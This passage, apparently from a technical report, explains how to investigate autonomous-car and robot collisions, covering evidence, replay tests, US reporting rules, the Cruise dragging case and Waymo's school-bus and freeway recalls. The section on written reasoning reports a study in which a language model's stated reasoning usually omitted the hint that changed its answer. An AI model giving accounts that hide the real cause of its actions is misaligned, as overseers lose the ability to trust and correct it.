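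Some people argue that delaying the release of self-driving cars leads to more deaths. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which modelled the release of cars only slightly safer than human drivers and found that releasing them early prevented more harm than waiting for much better ones. The argument is strong if average safety has improved and the cars replace human driving. It does not justify leaving a known, repeated failure unaddressed, since a company can often exclude the place or weather where the failure occurs and keep the rest of the benefit.

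Before each stage, the developer should also decide what would make it return to an earlier one, because pressure to continue grows once customers depend on the service. For example, it might go back if even one car moves off while a school bus still shows its stop signal. A limit based on injuries would take effect too late, since many cars could make the same error before one hit a child.

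## Investigating a collision and checking the repair

When a failure is serious enough that the developer must return to an earlier stage, someone has to find out why the machine failed and then check that the repair works. The evidence may not last long, because many machines overwrite their logs as storage fills up, and an automatic update can replace the software that was running when the machine failed.

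### From the scene to the cause

Before anyone examines the logs, the people at the scene have to keep the machine from moving again, because its software may still be wrong about where the injured person is. A car should stay where it is until someone has looked underneath. Cutting power to a robot arm usually locks its brakes, which can keep a hand trapped, so staff need to know how to release the brakes manually and should not rely on the policy to lift the arm.

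An engineer then blocks updates and copies the evidence. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, is a useful guide to what to keep. For each incident, it asks for:

- the software version, precise enough to capture every update
- video from at least 30 seconds before the event to 30 seconds after it
- the car's planned paths and speed, and the paths it predicted for other road users, synchronised with the video
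- any remote assistance, with its timing and video
- whether the car was inside its operating domain and whether any system was degraded

For a robot, the engineer should add the exact instruction, the motor readings and the capture time of the image used to generate each action chunk. If the VLA uses flow matching, the engineer also needs the random noise used to generate each movement, because the same network can produce a different movement from the same images if the noise differs.

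The next step is to put all the records on one clock. If the camera's clock and the car's log differ by 0.2 s, an engineer will misplace a car travelling at 50 km/h by 2.8 m, enough to make a late detection look prompt. The impact helps align the records because it appears as a jolt in the video and a spike in the accelerometer data.

Here is an invented timeline for the robot that reaches for the mug. This robot has a planner that lists objects.

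| Time before contact | What the video shows | What the software lists | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 s | A mug on the table | Mug | Starts to reach |
| 1.0 s | A hand enters from the right | Mug | Keeps reaching |
| 0.7 s | The hand is beside the mug | Mug, cloth | Keeps reaching |
| 0.5 s | The hand closes on the mug | Mug, cloth | Starts a chunk that passes through the "cloth" |
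| 0 s | Contact | Mug, cloth | Stops when joint torque rises |

The investigator looks for the first wrong internal state, where the software's representation of the scene does not fit the sensor data it had. At 1.0 s the list lacks a hand, but this is a delay because the software is still working from an image taken before the hand appeared. The first error is at 0.7 s, when the software has an image of the hand but lists a cloth. The path planned at 0.5 s would be reasonable if the object were a cloth.

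Tracing a collision forwards from the start helps because almost everything looks wrong just before contact. In Tempe, Uber's software had been discarding Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions for several seconds before the late braking, which was the most obvious failure.

A VLA may have no object list to inspect, but an investigator can train a simple classifier on its internal features, as Cercola and colleagues did with Alpamayo-1.5. If the classifier detects the obstacle, the information reached the network, though the policy may not have used it.

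To test a suspected cause, the engineer replays the event unchanged, then replays it with only that cause removed. If the policy includes random noise, each version needs many runs. Suppose the arm touches the hand in 14 of 20 unchanged runs, 13 of 20 with the delay removed, and 1 of 20 with the label corrected. The wrong label then accounts for most of the risk, while the effect of the delay is too small to distinguish from chance. If the arm never touches the hand in the unchanged replay, the record is missing something, and a run without contact after the label is corrected doesn't show that the label was the cause.

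| Change in the replay | If the collision no longer happens, suspect |
|---|---|
| Clear images instead of degraded ones | Sensor |
| The correct object and position | Recognition |
| A hidden person or an earlier order kept in the record | Memory |
| The same objects, but a different choice of action | Decision |
| The same commands, issued without the delay | Timing |
| The correct answer from a remote assistant | Human assistance |
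| Normal braking instead of the recorded braking | A broken part |

Recorded images are valid only while the machine follows its original path. Once the arm moves differently, the camera would have had another view, so the engineer has to continue in a simulator. More than one change may prevent the same collision. In Santa Monica, either slightly earlier braking or a slightly lower speed would have prevented it. An investigator should report both, even if one change is much easier to make.

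### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

Some driving models write out their reasoning before they plan a path. That text may not explain a crash, because the network learned to produce text that resembles good explanations and may compute the path largely from other information. In Manalu and colleagues' tests, Alpamayo-1.5's path matched the direction named in its reasoning less than half the time.

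Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) showed the problem more directly in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to questions for language models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to follow a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. Someone who had only the written reasoning would usually have missed the real cause of the change. The percentage does not apply to a car, because the study used text questions and models that are now old.

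An engineer can test whether the model's text controlled the path by editing the text, for example from "pass on the left" to "stop", and generating the path again from the same images. If the path stays the same, the text did not control it. Asking the model afterwards why it acted is less useful, because it has no record of its earlier computation and generates a new answer.

The text can still narrow the search. If a model wrote "stopped vehicle ahead" two seconds before its car hit that vehicle, the cameras were probably working, and the investigator can examine the model's decision first.

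Company filings need similar care. In its school-bus recall, Waymo wrote that the system "reasoned that it should proceed". That is the company's description, and the public form includes no log that outsiders could use to check it.

### Crash reports and federal investigations

In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since 16 June 2025, requires companies to report many crashes that involve automated driving. It applies if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a driver taking over just before impact does not exempt the company from reporting.

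A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The deadline for the most serious crashes used to be one day, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. For driverless cars, companies must also report, by the 15th of the following month, less severe crashes that cause property damage, according to Truck Driver News' *automated vehicles face new crash reporting review*.

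A crash involving driver assistance no longer counts merely because the car needed towing. Consumer Reports' *transportation department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises this change. If a car with driver assistance hit a barrier and had to be towed, the crash could be missing from the data, while the same crash in a driverless car would appear. Comparing the raw counts would therefore favour driver assistance.

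Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* gave April 2026 as the order's expiry date and described plans for a permanent rule. In May 2026, NHTSA sought approval to reinstate the data collection for three years (*Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*).

The order covers crashes, so it produces no report when a car passes a loading school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anything. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation after a media report about one car in Atlanta. A deployer that monitors only reportable crashes would miss these failures until one injured somebody.

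NHTSA's defect investigations usually begin with a preliminary evaluation, in which staff collect reports and question the company. The Santa Monica collision is at that stage. If the concern remains, the agency can open an engineering analysis, as it has for Tesla's FSD in poor visibility, to collect more detailed data and sometimes run its own tests. It can then ask the company for a recall. If the company refuses, the agency can order one after giving the company a chance to respond.

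Companies often file a recall before that. Waymo's school-bus recall came less than eight weeks after the preliminary evaluation opened, without an engineering analysis. If failures continue after a recall, NHTSA can open a recall query to examine whether the remedy works and covers the right vehicles. A query does not mean that the remedy failed.

### When a robot injures someone

No equivalent of the Standing General Order exists for robots. The duty to report depends on who was hurt and where, as the table shows.

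| Who is hurt | Who reports | What triggers the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker in the United States | The employer, to the workplace regulator OSHA | A death | 8 hours |
| | | Admission to hospital, an amputation or the loss of an eye | 24 hours |
| Someone using a home robot in the United States | The maker, importer, distributor or seller, to the Consumer Product Safety Commission | Information suggesting a hazardous defect or an unreasonable risk of serious injury | 24 hours, after an inquiry of up to 10 working days |
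| A member of the public hurt by a business's activity in Great Britain | The business in charge, to the safety regulator | A death, or a trip straight from the scene to hospital for treatment | Notice without delay, report within 10 days |

If a robot breaks a worker's finger and a doctor treats it without admitting the worker to hospital, a US employer normally has to record the injury in its injury log but does not have to call OSHA. A call to OSHA covers the time, the place and a brief description of the incident, but not the software version. The employer may not have the model's logs, which often belong to the robot's maker.

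Whether a company must report a problem with a home robot depends on what it knows about the product, so an injury does not automatically lead to a report. A maker that blames the owner for standing too close may decide it has nothing to report. An injury to a spectator at a show may fall outside both American systems. If a robot in the United States kicked a child as the G1 did in Xinjiang, no general federal rule would require the organiser to report it, although the maker might have to if the robot counted as a consumer product.

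These gaps help explain why so little is known about injuries from VLA-controlled robots. Deployers can collect some of the missing information by requiring every site to report all contact with people, including harmless contact, and by writing access to the maker's logs into the purchase contract.

### Cruise: an error after the impact and an incomplete report

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph.

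The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and published its report in January 2024, including a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. According to Exponent, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic makes sense after a minor side impact. One of the car's side cameras captured the woman's legs, but the software did not track her, so the planner treated the road as clear.

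The error that caused the dragging came after the first contact. An investigator who ended the timeline at that contact would have asked only whether the car could have braked sooner. The timeline has to continue until the machine reaches a safe state and nobody is in contact with it. In its letter to Waymo, NHTSA likewise asks for crash video that continues until the vehicle has come to a stable stop.

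In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a similar collision. Cruise had estimated that such an event could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so a fleet with this flaw could easily have driven several million miles without such an event and without anyone noticing the flaw.

Cruise's handling of the evidence did more damage to the company. Its staff showed regulators video the next day but did not mention the dragging aloud, and connection problems interrupted the video in some meetings. Its first written crash report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and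 agreed to a $500,000 fine. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. A company can avoid this part of the failure by describing the whole event in writing, including what the machine did after the impact, before it knows the cause.

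### School buses: the behaviour outlasted the recall

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. From September 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then passed it too early. Waymo's recall report, 25E084, traces this to a software release on 20 August that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The change interacted with existing software for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and some cars then treated themselves as blocking the bus.

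Waymo detected the first known case, which occurred on 22 September, through its own monitoring. Its engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such events, and the company installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The correction stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way over waiting for the bus. NHTSA's copy of the recall report lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

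By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations. Five came after Waymo had assured the district that updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report, though some of those cars may not yet have had the final software. The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were getting on and off buses. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had stopped and whether it would file a recall. Waymo agreed to the recall but declined to suspend service, saying it believed its updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

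A case from 12 January 2026, two months after the repair, shows that the same behaviour can have another cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, without hitting anyone.

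The software correction may have worked perfectly here, because the car waited for an answer and proceeded only after receiving a wrong one. The failure belongs under human assistance in the replay table above, and a test of the corrected priorities would not have found it.

The design also gave one answer a great deal of influence. Suppose the car's own software puts the probability of active signals at 90%, and assistants answer correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the probability is still

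0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

A one-in-six chance that children are getting on a bus is more than enough reason for the car to wait. The NTSB has not published the car's estimate, so this calculation illustrates a safer rule and does not reconstruct the event. Under that rule, the car would move only after detecting that the lights were off and the arm had folded back.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency says most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the remedy. It wants to know whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The total number of incidents is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

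The failure rate could have fallen even if most of the incidents happened after the repair. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week when the investigation opened, and the fleet has driven more since. If there were 20 incidents in the 16 million miles before the repair and 30 in the 120 million miles after it, 60% would have happened afterwards, but the rate per mile would have fallen by 80%. A better measure would be incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus, and NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of such encounters in its December letter. Even with a much lower rate, the recall would not achieve its stated purpose if cars kept passing loading buses.

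Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times. This deserves some weight because the 12 citations in the recall report came within about seven weeks. At that pace, Waymo would have received about 34 more in the roughly 20 school weeks between April and early November. Chance cannot plausibly explain receiving none, so either the cars improved or enforcement changed.

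However, citations undercount violations, and the first known violation did not lead to one. If police cite one violation in five, n bus encounters without a citation show with 95% confidence only that the violation rate is below about 15/n, five times the usual limit from the rule of three. Waymo's reply and NHTSA's finding can both be true if most of the later incidents happened before the spring. The dates of the incidents would resolve much of the apparent conflict.

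Human drivers also pass school buses. In the January case, five other vehicles passed the same bus, and Waymo's safety board considered human violation rates before it decided on the recall. Comparing Waymo with human drivers is a fair way to judge its overall risk, but it is a weaker argument against a temporary pause around school buses. Waymo can keep its whole fleet away from a known problem for a few hours a day, which no city can do with its human drivers.

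### Closed freeway lanes: a second recall within six months

The first closed-lane failures of 2026 listed in Waymo's recall report, 26E035, happened in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones that marked the closure.

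Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it could identify and address the root causes. It recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. According to the amended report that NHTSA published in July, new software improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also changed its handling of planned closures and allowed more remote assistance. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and all affected cars had the new software by 29 June.

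The remedy addressed both a recognition error and a wrong priority, but the amended report still left the cause field blank. Correcting both makes sense when engineers cannot separate them. But unless Waymo knew how much each had contributed, it could not be sure the new software would handle a closure with a different layout.

Rivers reports from the new recall documents that Waymo cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and another three times on 9 November. Waymo says none of the eleven entries caused a collision or an injury. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic across a freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

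California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The ban covers both testing and passenger service, and the department called the driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The department said the Burlingame entries happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo then took its cars off freeways in its other markets too.

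On 19 November the company filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles and includes its sixth-generation system. At the end of the month it still had no final remedy, so the only protection in place was to keep the cars off freeways. (Recall 26E087, for the police officer's order, has the same date and a finished update.)

The public accounts do not give the number of closures the cars encountered, so they do not show whether the June software reduced the rate of these entries. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, Waymo's service area in California also grew in August, which may have exposed the cars to more closures.

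The number of cars involved can also be misleading. Seven cars failed on one day in May and three on one day in November, but cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same row of cones. A developer should therefore count different closures as well as cars, because a hundred cars that pass one closure correctly provide little more evidence than the first did.

### How to test a remedy

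The test should check for the dangerous behaviour, whatever its cause. For the buses, a failure is any time a car passes a bus while its lights are flashing or its arm is out, even if a remote assistant gave permission. For the freeways, a failure is any entry into a closed lane, whether it is closed by signs, cones or a police car. With a narrower test, engineers can confirm that they removed one cause but miss another that still makes the machine fail.

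Developers must test the repair on scenes that are new to the software. If they retrain a network on the seven Bay Area entries and then replay those entries, a clean result may show only that the network learned those layouts. Replaying them is still worthwhile, because a repair that fails the original scenes is useless, but the decision should rest on scenes that the engineers who wrote the repair have not seen. Those scenes should vary in ways that matter on the road, such as missing cones, rain at night, or a bus stopped beyond a hill. The old software must take the same test, because if it also passes, the test is too easy to show any improvement.

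Before the test, developers should agree on how many scenes to run and how many failures to accept. In a test of 3,000 varied bus encounters, for example, a single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 630, so the team needs more encounters or another repair.

Agreeing on the count beforehand prevents developers from repeating a test until they get the result they want. A system that fails in 1% of scenes has a 37% chance of passing all 100 scenes in a fresh set. If the team runs five such sets on unchanged software and keeps the best result, that result has a 90% chance of showing no failures. The record should therefore include every set the team ran.

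Until the repair passes its checks, the machine should not operate in the conditions where the failure occurs. Waymo restricted its cars in this way for freeways and floods, but not for school buses, although the Austin school district had proposed suitable hours for a restriction. The restriction must also be checked, because a car that relies on a map of planned roadworks can still encounter an emergency closure.

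The machine can then return to service in stages. The new software might first run in cars driven by humans, planning a path past real closures without steering. Engineers would count how often the planned path entered a closed lane. Next, the cars could drive themselves with a safety driver, which Waymo may do on freeways outside California, according to Engadget. Driverless trips might then resume on a few freeways with no planned roadworks before the company restores the full network.

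Someone outside the repair team should decide when each restriction ends. California requires Waymo to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway situations before they return to freeways. The published accounts don't specify how many scenes the cars must be tested on or how many failures are allowed. If Waymo and the department agreed on those figures before the next round of tests, neither could change the standard to fit the results.
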